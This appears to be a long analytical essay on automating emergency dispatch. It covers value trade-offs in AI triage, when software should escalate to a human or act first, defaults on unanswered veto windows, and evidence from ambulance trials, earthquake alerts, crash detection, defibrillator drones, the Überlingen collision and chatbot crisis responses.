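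Asking a language model the same question repeatedly doesn't reliably reveal a conflict between values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 language models. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options that favoured different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or preventing harm. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models, asked each question ten times, gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. The variation in a model's answers was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were (the average correlation was −0.005), although the models often mentioned values on both sides. The dilemmas were not dispatch calls, but the results suggest that self-consistency checks would report high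 confidence in many cases that divide doctors.

### Values set before anyone calls

Software that ranks patients already has a judgment about who comes first built into it. In MADLAD, the Swedish trial, Spangler and colleagues weighted the model's four predicted outcomes in the ratio 4:2:1:1. The table applies those weights to two invented patients.

| Predicted outcome | Weight | Patient X | Patient Y |
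|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal first assessment by the crew | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Transport to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 | 20% | 15% |
| Treatment by the crew | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Hospital admission within 72 hours, or death within 30 days | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| **Score with the trial's weights** | | **2.70** | **2.40** |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **1.30** | **1.65** |

The ambulance goes to patient X under the trial's weights but to patient Y under equal weights. In the last outcome, a death and a hospital admission also count as the same event.

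Spangler and colleagues set the weights so that the score would behave like the National Early Warning Score, and they report no formal involvement of patients or the public. Matching a well-tested score is technically sensible, but it defines need as abnormal vital signs. As a result, the model favoured patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, and general complaints of old age more than the dispatchers did. The researchers acknowledge that their outcomes may not capture the need for an ambulance perfectly.

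The trial excluded calls more than 30 minutes apart and cases that distance should decide. These exclusions removed many of the situations in which equal access or waiting time would conflict with sending help to the sickest patient first. The trial therefore tested how well people identify the sickest patient once somebody has decided that the sickest goes first.

Any escalation threshold also depends on a value judgement about how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, and with a language model, possibly nobody has made that judgement. Yamin and colleagues found that models' default behaviour implied that misses were anywhere from moderately to much worse than false alarms, depending on the model and how much step-by-step reasoning it did. A centre that reduced the reasoning to get faster answers could change its tolerance for missed emergencies without knowing it.

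A model's miss rate also depends on how the evaluators classify the cases that doctors find hardest. Yamin and colleagues' main analysis followed an earlier study in leaving out the 384 of 960 cases in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure about an immediate trip to the emergency department. A second analysis counted such patients as emergencies and added textbook cases, which raised the share of emergencies from 11% to 51%.

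Yamin and colleagues argue that no ratio is right everywhere, because a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic can reasonably want different trade-offs. A dispatch centre should at least record its ratio and the name of whoever approved it.

### Ways to trigger escalation on ethical grounds

The simplest trigger is a list of situations in which a person decides however confident the software is.

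| Situation | What is in conflict | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of care | The patient's right to refuse, and the chance that illness is clouding his judgement | The patient declines an ambulance but the estimated risk is high |
| Suicidal caller | The caller's safety, and her wishes and privacy | Any mention of self-harm |
| Police or a health team | Protection from violence, and the harm police may do to someone in crisis | A mental-health crisis with any report of threatening behaviour |
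| Forced entry | Privacy and property, and the chance that someone inside is dying | Nobody answers the door or the phone |
| Danger to the crew | The crew's safety, and the patient's wait while police secure the scene | Mention of a weapon, violence, fire or chemicals |

Police1's list already reserves suicidal callers for human dispatchers. In one of Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, physicians and models had to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will, which would protect him but override his wishes. Both groups were sharply divided, so a better model wouldn't remove the need for a human to decide.

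A list based on what callers say would miss the conflict between the asthma patient and the farmer, because neither caller mentions it. The dispatch software can detect it by checking whether more patients are waiting than ambulances are free. Swedish dispatchers submitted 1,845 comparisons of patients in this situation in under four years, a little more than one a day. At that rate, sending every one to a person would add little work, though a large city would have many more.

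The software could also work out which patient would come first under each principle and escalate only when the answers differ. If each of four principles picked one of two patients at random, all four choices would match only one time in eight, and a person would have to decide the other seven-eighths of cases. In practice, the share sent to a person would be lower because the principles overlap. The sickest patient, for example, is often also the one who would benefit most. Adding another principle can raise that share but not lower it.

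Simple formulas can apply principles such as "first come, first served" exactly. A centre that used a language model for each principle would also escalate cases because of the models' mistakes. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) instructed models to follow particular values in 62 written triage scenarios. Their best model made the intended choice about 85% of the time. If four such models made independent mistakes, all four would choose the right patient in only about 52% of the cases where the principles agreed, and almost half of those cases would go to a person unnecessarily. The models tested were small and dated from 2023, so newer ones should do better.

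Asking software to label the values at stake in a call has a different problem, because experts don't agree on the labels. Physicians marked whether each option in Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas promoted, violated or did not affect each of four values, and two physicians gave the same mark 59% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all.

Philosophers have tried to handle doubt about moral principles the same way as doubt about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend assigning each moral theory a probability of being right, scoring each option under each theory, and choosing the option with the highest expected score.

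Take only two of the principles, sickest first and most lives saved, and let c be the probability that sickest first is right. Under that principle the man leads by 30 points of risk (60% against 30%). Under the other, the woman leads by 20 points (25 against 5). The method sends the ambulance to the man if

30c > 20(1 − c),

which means c is above 40%. The software could escalate when the people who set c can't say which side of 40% it falls on.

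The method's weakness is that it treats a point under one principle as equal to a point under the other. If points of benefit count double, the limit rises to 57%, and no measurement can settle which weighting is right. "First come, first served" is even harder to include, because someone would have to decide how many points of risk a four-minute lead equals. The method is therefore more useful for showing a committee what its choice depends on than for making the choice during a call.

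*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* examines when to delegate to a system whose values may differ from one's own. It concludes that the decision depends on how different the values are, how accurate the system is, and which actions are open to it. Trusting a system with every possible problem requires nearly identical values, but a dispatch centre can limit the available actions, for example by letting the software choose between patients only when every principle favours the same one.

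### In the Moment

In the Moment is a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build software that makes difficult triage decisions as a particular person would. When announcing it, DARPA (2022) pointed out that two experienced military leaders may decide the same case differently. According to Army Technology, the programme's manager, Matt Turek, defined difficult triage decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree. Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to an algorithm, so the programme mainly measures that willingness.

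To find out what a medic values, researchers give her a series of written cases with no agreed answer. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) measured two preferences, one for saving the most lives and one for saving patients likely to recover good function. Someone who scores high on the first might treat several moderately injured soldiers before one who is close to death. Because the same person doesn't always choose the same way, they described each medic by the distribution of her choices instead of a single number. They then calculated the software's alignment with her, meaning how closely the distribution of its choices matched hers.

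Developers have aligned the software in two main ways. Hu and colleagues wrote one instruction describing a strong form of a value and another describing a weak form. They sampled five answers under each, counted one set as votes for an option and the other as votes against, and chose the winner. This raised the best model's rate of intended choices from about half to about 85%. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method in which the language model only rates how strongly each option expresses a value. The software then uses ordinary arithmetic to pick the option closest to the person's own score, so a reviewer can check the two steps separately.

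*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of alignment changing who is treated first. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unaligned software prioritizes the thief, but software instructed to weigh moral desert prioritizes the other person because he has more "moral merit".

Researchers needed several attempts to find a link between alignment and trust in the software. In Cohn and colleagues' trial with 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not predict trust for either preference. The team then shortened the scenarios, added an injury severity score for each casualty, and showed people the options the software had rejected. After these changes, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the preference about saving lives, but results for the other preference were weak or inconsistent. It predicted them for both preferences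 only after the researchers rescored the same data with a new method. They developed that method because the first scoring had done poorly, so the finding needs to be tested on new data.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military medical staff. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Yet when staff had to choose between aligned and unaligned software, they picked the aligned version 85% of the time. These results are compatible because even a slight preference shows up in a forced choice. According to Kitware, 85% was also the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60%.

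British and American scientists ran further trials in England in October 2025. Participants judged the choices of a "medic" and were told only afterwards that it was software. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the British defence laboratory Dstl in March 2026, describes the trials but gives no results.

None of these studies shows that patients do better. At most, they show that people prefer to delegate to something that shares their priorities, some of which an ambulance service would want to eliminate. McVay and colleagues, for instance, measured how far medics favour casualties from their own unit. A dispatcher might well trust software that shared her preference for her own neighbourhood. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that before a model is steered towards different values, somebody has to decide which values are acceptable.

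Kitware's position on human control has varied. It says the second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security, aims for "human-off-the-loop delegation" in high-stakes domains. But Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) says that high-stakes AI in healthcare should work with a human in the loop who can always override it.

### Who should decide

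One argument for sending value conflicts to a person is that she may know something no rule anticipated. The dispatcher choosing between the asthma patient and the farmer might know that a retired nurse lives next door to one of them. *Not someone, but something* (2025) argues that patients trust clinicians partly because clinicians see such context and take personal and professional responsibility for what they do. The family of the patient who has to wait can ask a dispatcher why. If software made the choice, they need someone else who can explain it and has the authority to change the rule.

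Reasonable disagreement about values is a reason both for and against handing the decision to a human. Chandak and colleagues warn that one model deployed unchecked would apply its own priorities to a very large number of patients, whereas many dispatchers bring many views. But each patient gets only one dispatcher. In each of the 24 dilemmas where neither option had the support of more than 70% of physicians, two physicians picked at random would disagree at least 42% of the time. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the broader point that even experts may not agree on one consistent set of preferences. Without an agreed principle, escalation can therefore make the outcome depend on which dispatcher is on shift.

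People are inconsistent even when they have a rule. *START*, a quick method for sorting casualties after a disaster, relies on a few simple signs such as breathing and the ability to follow commands. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* describes exercises in which clinicians applied START to actors made up to look wounded. The clinicians' mistakes were linked to the severity of injuries to particular parts of the body. The clinicians seem to have looked at the wounds as well as the signs. Some of that may have been good judgement, but it means two patients with the same signs could get different priorities.

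Hospitals faced the same choice between rules and individual judgement in spring 2020, when they feared running out of ventilators. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) argued that doctors at the bedside should not have to improvise such decisions or make them alone. It recommended setting guidelines in advance to keep decisions consistent and spare doctors the emotional burden. It also rejected "first come, first served" for urgent treatment, partly because that rule favours people who live near a hospital, which is also the farmer's complaint.

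A written rule also lets people object before it harms them, and it can be corrected faster than hundreds of private judgements. On 20 March 2020 England's health guidance body, NICE, advised using a frailty scale to help decide who should get critical care. The scale rates people partly by how much help they need in daily life, so it could count a healthy person with a stable disability as frail. Disability groups objected, and five days later NICE changed the guideline to say doctors should not use the scale for younger people or people with stable long-term disabilities.

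The case for advance rules is stronger in dispatch, where there is no time to call a committee, but it supports setting the principle in advance more than setting every decision. A service can decide publicly whether the sickest patients or those expected to benefit most come first, let dispatchers depart from that order if they record why, and review their reasons later. If software uses a hidden cost ratio, the public can't examine the rule and the dispatcher can't explain it.

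### Unequal errors between groups

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still make more mistakes about some people. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from five large companies and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The systems are old now, but the pattern matters for escalation because software that sends unclear calls to a person will more often escalate callers it understands poorly. Suppose it escalates 40% of one group's calls and 20% of another's, and the mean wait for a person is 92 seconds, as in the earlier queue example. The average added wait is 37 seconds for the first group and 18 seconds for the second, even if every escalated caller eventually gets the right answer.

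Errors can also enter through the measure used to judge the software. The National Early Warning Score includes blood oxygen, which crews usually measure with a clip on the finger. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues found that when the clip showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, blood tests showed a true level below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A triage tool tested against the score could miss these patients and still agree with it perfectly.

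Spangler and colleagues found that age and sex added no information about how sick patients were beyond the model's score. They did not report the same check for language or ethnicity. The trial also included only patients with a Swedish personal identity number, so it can't show how the tool works for people without one, such as tourists and some recent migrants.

Human triage is unequal too. In their study of more than five million emergency-department visits, Sax and colleagues (2023) found that the risk of under-triage was nearly a fifth higher for Black patients than for white patients. Handing a case to a person may therefore replace the automated system's unequal errors with human ones, so a centre has to measure both.

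If a dispatch service finds that its software misses more emergencies among callers who need an interpreter, it can lower the risk threshold for sending them an ambulance. This would catch more of their emergencies, but it would also cause more needless runs, and callers with the same estimated risk would be treated differently depending on their language. Better interpreting and better data would reduce the problem without these drawbacks. Until they are available, the service has to choose between missing emergencies at similar rates across language groups and treating callers with the same estimated risk alike.

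## Letting the machine act first

Under the rules described so far, an escalated call waits until a person has decided. A centre can instead let the software act first and have a person check its decision while the ambulance is on its way or while a timer runs. Patients who need help then get it sooner, but some crews will set off without anyone's approval.

### Four designs

The table sets out four arrangements between asking first and full automation. The times are invented examples.

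| Design | What starts it | Timer | If nobody responds | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send, then confirm | The estimated risk passes a threshold during the call | None; checking continues while the crew drives | The crew keeps going | Needless runs tie up crews |
| Veto window | The software picks a crew | 15 seconds | The crew gets the alert | A busy dispatcher lets bad choices through |
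| Act if no operator answers | A call has waited too long | 60 seconds in the queue | The software handles the call | The software works alone mostly during surges |
| Prepare and wait | The software picks a crew | None | Nothing happens | The patient waits until the dispatcher is free |

In the case of the son whose mother is "breathing funny", the software in the first design alerts the nearest crew as soon as it detects those words, while the call-taker keeps asking questions. If the mother turns out to have hiccups, the call-taker cancels the crew.

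The third design, unlike the others, is triggered by the length of the queue, which doesn't indicate how ill the caller is. A centre therefore has to combine it with a limit on the kinds of call the software may handle, as New Orleans does for crash reports. The fourth is close to what ordinary dispatch software already does. It saves typing but doesn't shorten the wait for the dispatcher's attention.

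### What happens on silence

A dispatcher who is busy with another call can't use a veto button, so what the system does by default matters more than the button. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 ambulances, of which 600 are needed. The dispatcher reviews 700 proposals in time and judges them all correctly. The other 300 expire without review, and of those ambulances, 180 are needed and 120 are not.

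| | Needed ambulances held up | Needless ambulances sent |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means "send" | 0 | 120 |
| Silence means "hold" | 180 | 0 |

The dispatcher, screen and button are the same in both rows. The rows would be identical if she had time for every proposal, so the choice of default has the most effect on the busiest nights.

The safe default also depends on what the software proposes. Suppose it proposes sending 1,000 callers to a nurse line, and 50 of them need an ambulance. If proposals take effect unless the dispatcher objects, and the dispatcher again reviews 70% of them in time, about 15 people who need an ambulance will be sent to the nurse line without anyone having checked. A centre can avoid this by letting the software send an ambulance when the dispatcher doesn't respond, but requiring the dispatcher's approval to refuse one.

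English ambulance services have used both defaults for the same check. Category 2 is the second most urgent group of calls in England and includes suspected strokes and heart attacks. Under a national scheme, clinicians ring some of these patients back to see whether they need an ambulance. HSJ (2023) reported that the West Midlands service had begun holding back ambulances for some category 2 calls for up to 23 minutes to allow time for the check. Services in London, the South West and the East Midlands sent an ambulance as soon as one was free, even if the clinician hadn't finished. Some patients there got an ambulance before the check was complete, which wastes part of the clinician's work but avoids holding ambulances back for a phone call.

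If the window expires without a response, the dispatcher may have agreed with the proposal or may never have seen it. A centre that counts every expired window as an approval will overstate how much human checking it has, so it should log expired windows separately.

### Whether anyone can undo the mistake

Before letting software act first, a centre can ask whether someone can reverse the action. It can also ask the easily overlooked question of whether anyone will learn in time that the action needs reversing.

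| Mistake | Who finds out | What the centre can do | What is lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a crew needlessly | The call-taker during the call, or the crew on arrival | Recall the crew | The crew's time, and the wait of anyone who needed it |
| Delaying a crew | Whoever picks up the case | Send the crew late | The minutes already gone |
| Closing a call as harmless | Possibly nobody | Send a crew if the caller rings again | Possibly the patient's life |

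A crew sent out unnecessarily discovers the mistake within minutes, when they find the person well, but a wrongly closed call can go unnoticed. The caller may trust the advice he got or may have lost consciousness, and the centre's records will show a call that ended normally.

A crew that is recalled is also unavailable until it turns back, and by then it may be farther from the next patient than when it started. How much this matters, compared with making patients wait, depends on how much a minute's delay harms them.

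### The price of a minute

The harm from waiting is best known for cardiac arrest. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,723 people in the Netherlands who had ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that an electric shock can stop, and whose collapse was witnessed. The first shock stopped it in 93% of patients who got one within six minutes of the emergency call, but in 75% of those who waited more than 16 minutes. About half of the patients left hospital alive, and each extra minute of waiting was associated with a 6% lower probability of doing so. At that rate, a 50% chance of survival falls to about 47% with one more minute and about 37% with five.

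Other registries show the same pattern. *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention* (Goto, Funada and Goto, 2018) analysed 553,426 cardiac arrests of all kinds in Japan and found that each additional minute of response time lowered the odds of surviving with good brain function by 11%. *Identifying the relative importance of predictors of survival* reports that survival halves over the first ten minutes of delay between collapse and the start of resuscitation.

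These figures are all observational, and patients who wait longer differ in other ways from those who don't. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* even found that patients who waited longer for medical contact were more likely to regain a pulse, probably because the groups contained different kinds of patients. The harm from each minute of delay is less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest, though this doesn't mean that delay helps.

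The 6% figure allows a rough comparison of the three mistakes. As in the earlier examples, a missed emergency has a weight of 100 and a needless run has a weight of 1. A minute's delay to a real arrest then has a weight of 6. The table leaves out the person's time and any errors the person might make.

| Probability of cardiac arrest | Send at once | Wait a minute for a person | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
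| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 20.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 5.40 | 90.00 |

Sending a unit at once becomes better than waiting a minute when the probability that the run is needed reaches about 14%. If the call-taker can recall the unit, and usually spots a needless run early enough to save nine tenths of it, that threshold falls to about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic is an argument against veto windows for suspected cardiac arrests. A patient in cardiac arrest loses about 1.5% of his chance of survival during a 15-second window. If the dispatcher uses the window to stop half of the needless runs and never stops a needed one, it is worth having only when the probability of an arrest is below 25%. If she also wrongly stops one needed run in a hundred, that limit falls to about 17%. She could avoid almost as much needless travel, without delaying anyone,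 by letting the crew leave immediately and recalling it 15 seconds later. Veto windows make more sense for actions that can't be reversed.

For most other patients, a minute matters much less. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) cites a British study of 12,319 people with apparently life-threatening emergencies, in which those who waited more than eight minutes were no more likely to die than those reached sooner. In the evaluation's own data from four English services, only 0.6% of emergency calls were cardiac arrests. A rule that suits cardiac arrest may therefore send crews too early to nearly everyone else.

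### England tries waiting longer

Turner and colleagues evaluated a national trial that tested this question. English ambulance services had a target of reaching about half of their patients within eight minutes. For all but the most urgent calls, the clock started no later than 60 seconds after the call was answered, even if the call-taker didn't yet know what was wrong. Services responded by sending vehicles early, sometimes several to one patient, and cancelling those they didn't need. In effect, they sent first and confirmed on the way, though they did so to meet the target rather than because they had calculated the risk.

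In the Dispatch on Disposition trial, call-takers had up to 180 seconds to finish their assessment before the service had to assign a vehicle. London and the South West began in February 2015, and four more services joined that October. Four others carried on as before and served as controls. The table compares the four services that joined in October with the controls.

| Change compared with controls | Red 1 (most urgent) | Red 2 (possibly life-threatening) | Green 2 (less urgent) |
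|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from call to assigning a vehicle | +12 s | +60 s | +288 s |
| Median time from call to arrival | No change | No change | +149 s |
| Ambulance-service vehicles assigned per incident | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

Red 2 patients waited a minute longer for the service to assign them a vehicle, but the vehicle reached them no later. Their slowest responses also became faster, with the 95th percentile falling by almost three minutes at the start of the trial and a little further each week. This was probably because services were wasting fewer vehicles, so more were free nearby when the assessment ended. Part of the improvement came from less urgent patients waiting longer.

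The report also highlights a 6.6 percentage point rise in the share of Red 2 patients reached within eight minutes. This rise is less convincing than the time from call to arrival, because the trial allowed the eight-minute clock to start later. Turner and colleagues argue that the gain is real, since the pilot services also waited longer before sending vehicles.

They estimate that adopting the change throughout England would avoid 10,243 vehicle assignments a week, though some would have lasted only minutes before being cancelled. Recall was therefore saving less than it seemed to in the earlier arithmetic. Each cancelled assignment had little effect, but together they slowed the response to other patients.

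The evidence on safety is weaker. The services reported no serious incidents caused by the longer assessment, and they traced one delayed response to a call-taker's mistake. But the services were judging themselves, and they could easily have attributed a death after a slow response to the illness. None of the analyses of this phase compared survival in the pilot and control services.

Waiting longer helped only up to a point. When the South Western service allowed call-takers 240 seconds, it kept the benefits and perhaps gained a little more, but when it then allowed 300, some response times began to get worse. Turner and colleagues recommend allowing up to 240 seconds. Call timings from three services, including South Western, suggested a similar limit, because call-takers would have finished relatively few extra assessments with more time.

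The trial made only some callers wait. Call-takers began with three questions about consciousness and breathing, and a patient who was not breathing, or was unconscious with noisy breathing, got a vehicle immediately. They then matched the caller's first description of the problem to a list, and a few entries, such as choking, also triggered an immediate response. Figures from the four services show that such a list quickly becomes less selective as it grows.

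| What the opening questions found | Calls | Cardiac arrests | Calls per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response (Red 1) | 20,622 | 3,353 | 6 |
| Unconscious, but not Red 1 | 32,425 | 419 | 77 |
| Breathing problem | 91,136 | 240 | 380 |

The South Central service found that the original list caught fewer than half of its Red 1 incidents before the assessment ended. It added breathing problems, fits, strokes and other unconscious patients, which raised the share to about 77%. For breathing problems, this meant sending help early to 380 people to reach one cardiac arrest sooner. Many of the other 379 needed an ambulance anyway, but the service lost the chance to choose the right vehicle before sending one.

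In London, the opening questions cut the average time to identify a possible cardiac arrest from 65 seconds to 35. Turner and colleagues calculate that saving 30 seconds throughout England might prevent 272 deaths a year, based on an older finding that survival rises by 24% for every minute saved. The same calculation gives about 70 deaths if it uses the 6% per minute that Stieglis and colleagues found. Both estimates depend on a vehicle arriving 30 seconds sooner when it is assigned 30 seconds sooner, but the trial's Red 2 results show that earlier assignment doesn't always lead to earlier arrival.

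### Alerts and alarms that need no approval

Earthquake warnings go out without human confirmation because shaking may arrive seconds after the first sensors detect it. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for the western United States, estimates a quake's location and size from seismometers and passes a warning to phones. On 4 December 2025 it announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones buzzed in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, Reuters reported. A USGS geophysicist told the news agency that the system had overstated earthquakes before but that he knew of no previous false alert like this one.

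According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the software misread data from five stations. Three gave false readings because of one communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The safeguards against false signals did not stop the alert. Requiring several sensors to agree helps only when they fail independently. This limit also applies to a dispatch system that counts the caller's words, the transcript and the detector's score as three separate signs.

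USGS quickly removed the false report, but no one can recall a warning already sent to a phone. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress wrote that the alert had confused both emergency managers and the public, and asked how the system decides when to warn people. The direct harm was probably small, since people only had to take cover briefly, but the larger risk is that they will ignore the next warning.

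Crash detection in cars and phones also acts first, but it only calls a person. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to carry eCall, which calls the emergency number when an airbag inflates, sends the car's position and opens a voice line. If a recent iPhone detects what seems to be a severe crash, it sounds an alarm and calls for help after about 20 seconds unless the owner cancels.

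That default is right for an unconscious driver, but it fails for a conscious person who doesn't notice the alarm. In early 2023, *The New York Times* reported that the 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, had received 185 automatic calls in about ten days of the ski season. Skiers had fallen or stopped sharply and couldn't hear or feel their phones through their clothes. No ambulance had to leave until a person had assessed the call, but the assessments took up call-takers' time, over nine hours in total if each call took three minutes.

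Burglar alarms show when the opposite default, sending nobody unless a person confirms the problem, is reasonable. Many alarm companies can now send their data straight to a centre's dispatch software instead of phoning it in. This saves time and prevents spelling mistakes in addresses, but it doesn't reduce false alarms. According to Rana Sampson's guide for American police, *False Burglar Alarms*, 94% to 98% of burglar alarms are false. In 2000, Salt Lake City's police stopped responding to them unless someone at the scene had confirmed a problem, and their alarm responses fell by about 90%. The police can defend this default because mostly property is at stake, but it would be hard to justify for a fall alarm worn by an 85-year-old.

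### Drones with defibrillators

A drone carrying a defibrillator looks like an ideal candidate for acting first. It uses no ambulance, the centre can call it back in mid-air, and a minute matters more in cardiac arrest than in almost any other emergency. In western Sweden, up to five such drones covered about 200,000 people between 2020 and 2023. In *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators*, Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2026) listened to the calls for 123 deliveries that arrived before the ambulance. They excluded flights that the centre had aborted after take-off because the caller gave new information, but those flights show that recall works in practice.

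| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Drone delivered before the ambulance arrived | 123 |
| Bystander was giving chest compressions | 62 |
| Dispatcher told the caller to fetch the defibrillator | 30 |
| Someone attached it to the patient | 26 |
| It gave a shock | 4 |

Much of this drop is unavoidable. Half of the cases had no resuscitation under way, often because the patient showed signs of life or was clearly dead, and a defibrillator gives a shock only for certain heart rhythms. But in 32 of the 62 cases where someone was giving compressions, the dispatcher never told the caller to fetch the defibrillator. After the centre introduced a short course, written prompts and a colleague to remind dispatchers during the call, dispatchers gave this instruction in 58% of cases, up from 32%. Press coverage of the project grew over the same period, so these changes may not explain the whole increase.

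A caller alone with the patient has to stop compressions to fetch the defibrillator, and dispatchers referred these callers to it less often. *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response*, a British simulation with single bystanders, found a median time of 4 minutes 35 seconds from the drone's arrival to the first shock. Compressions stopped for about two and a half minutes, of which only 16 seconds were spent fetching the defibrillator. In Sweden, the drone's median lead over the ambulance was 3 minutes 14 seconds, even when the dispatcher sent someone to fetch the defibrillator. At the British pace, many ambulance crews would have arrived before the first shock.

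Interrupting compressions can also harm the patient. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (Cho and Sohn, 2026) estimates from Korean registry data that resuscitation by a bystander adds 5.2 percentage points to the share of patients who survive with good brain function. The registry did not record whether a bystander had helped in about 70% of otherwise eligible cases, so the estimate could be fairly inaccurate. Still, it suggests that instructions to start compressions should come before anything that depends on a drone.

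The wider record is still small. A May 2026 review by Cheng, Xu and colleagues, *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery*, found 18 studies of such drones. Only four involved real emergencies, and the review reported one documented survivor and no injuries. It also repeats a claim that drones arrive first in 93% of rural cases and 32% of urban ones. *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* points out that those figures come mainly from a computer model of past cardiac arrests around Stockholm, with a few test flights.

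Faster drone launches would help. In the British exercise, the drone took off 2 minutes 18 seconds after the call began, and software that launched it at the first sign of a cardiac arrest could save part of that time. Lee and colleagues include one study on predicting the ambulance's arrival time to help decide when a drone is worth sending. But automatic launch wouldn't solve the problem in Sweden, where rain, wind and closed airspace kept the drones on the ground much of the time.

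Launching police drones automatically is harder to justify on the same grounds. In Chula Vista, California, which began flying drones to 911 calls in 2018, an officer follows the incoming calls and decides when to launch. Software could launch a drone sooner, and the department could still recall it if the call turned out to be a false alarm, but by then it might have filmed someone's garden on the way.

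### When the person and the machine disagree

If software acts first and a person can step in, a crew may receive two different instructions. The danger of this became clear on 1 July 2002, when a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The units on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

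Less than a minute before the collision, the Swiss air traffic controller saw the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. He was working two desks alone, and technicians had switched off part of his warning system for maintenance. Seconds later, the Russian plane's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller and kept descending. The DHL crew also descended, following their own TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

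Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an addition. The controller had no display showing TCAS's instructions to either crew. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

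Dispatch needs an equally clear rule, but it should probably give priority to the human. TCAS takes priority because it coordinates both aircraft and has more recent data than the controller, so a pilot who overrides it disrupts that coordination. A dispatcher often has information that the software lacks, such as a bridge closure. Crews should therefore follow the dispatcher's instruction over the software's, and the system should cancel the software's instruction when she overrides it by radio. Otherwise the software may still count the crew as committed to the first job, or send a second crew to replace it. She also needs to see what the software has already told the crew, which the controller at Überlingen could not do.

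### Should a chatbot call for help?

People also describe emergencies to software that has no connection to a dispatch centre, such as when someone tells a chatbot that he doesn't want to be alive tomorrow. A former dispatcher, writing in Police1, explains that general chatbots such as ChatGPT cannot call or text 911, and that adding the ability would be difficult. A chat service often has no reliable address for the user. In the United States, it would also have to find the right local centre and give the dispatcher there a number to ring back. The software might mistake song lyrics or a dark joke for a suicide note and send police to someone's home.

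False alarms are a serious problem when emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, over a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Only some of them would have been in immediate danger. If one conversation in 10,000 involved immediate danger, the good detector from the earlier table would raise about 105 false alarms for every correct one.

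The effects of a police visit are also hard to reverse. Armed officers can frighten or injure someone in crisis, and the visit may discourage that person and others from confiding in a chatbot. But someone who has already taken an overdose may have told only the chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

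The former dispatcher proposes four alternatives:

- The chatbot shows buttons for calling 911, a crisis line or a trusted contact, and helps the user prepare for the call.
- The user sets up a safety profile in advance, with a verified address and phone number, which the chatbot can pass on with his permission.
- The chatbot connects the user to a crisis counsellor, who decides whether to call 911.
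- The chatbot sends the dispatch centre a data message in a standard format, and a supervisor there decides whether to act on it.

The counsellor is the best of these for most cases. Connecting someone to a counsellor by mistake takes a few minutes and does little harm, and the counsellor can ask questions that distinguish a joke from a plan. Most data messages, like most burglar alarms, would be false, and a busy supervisor would have to sort them.

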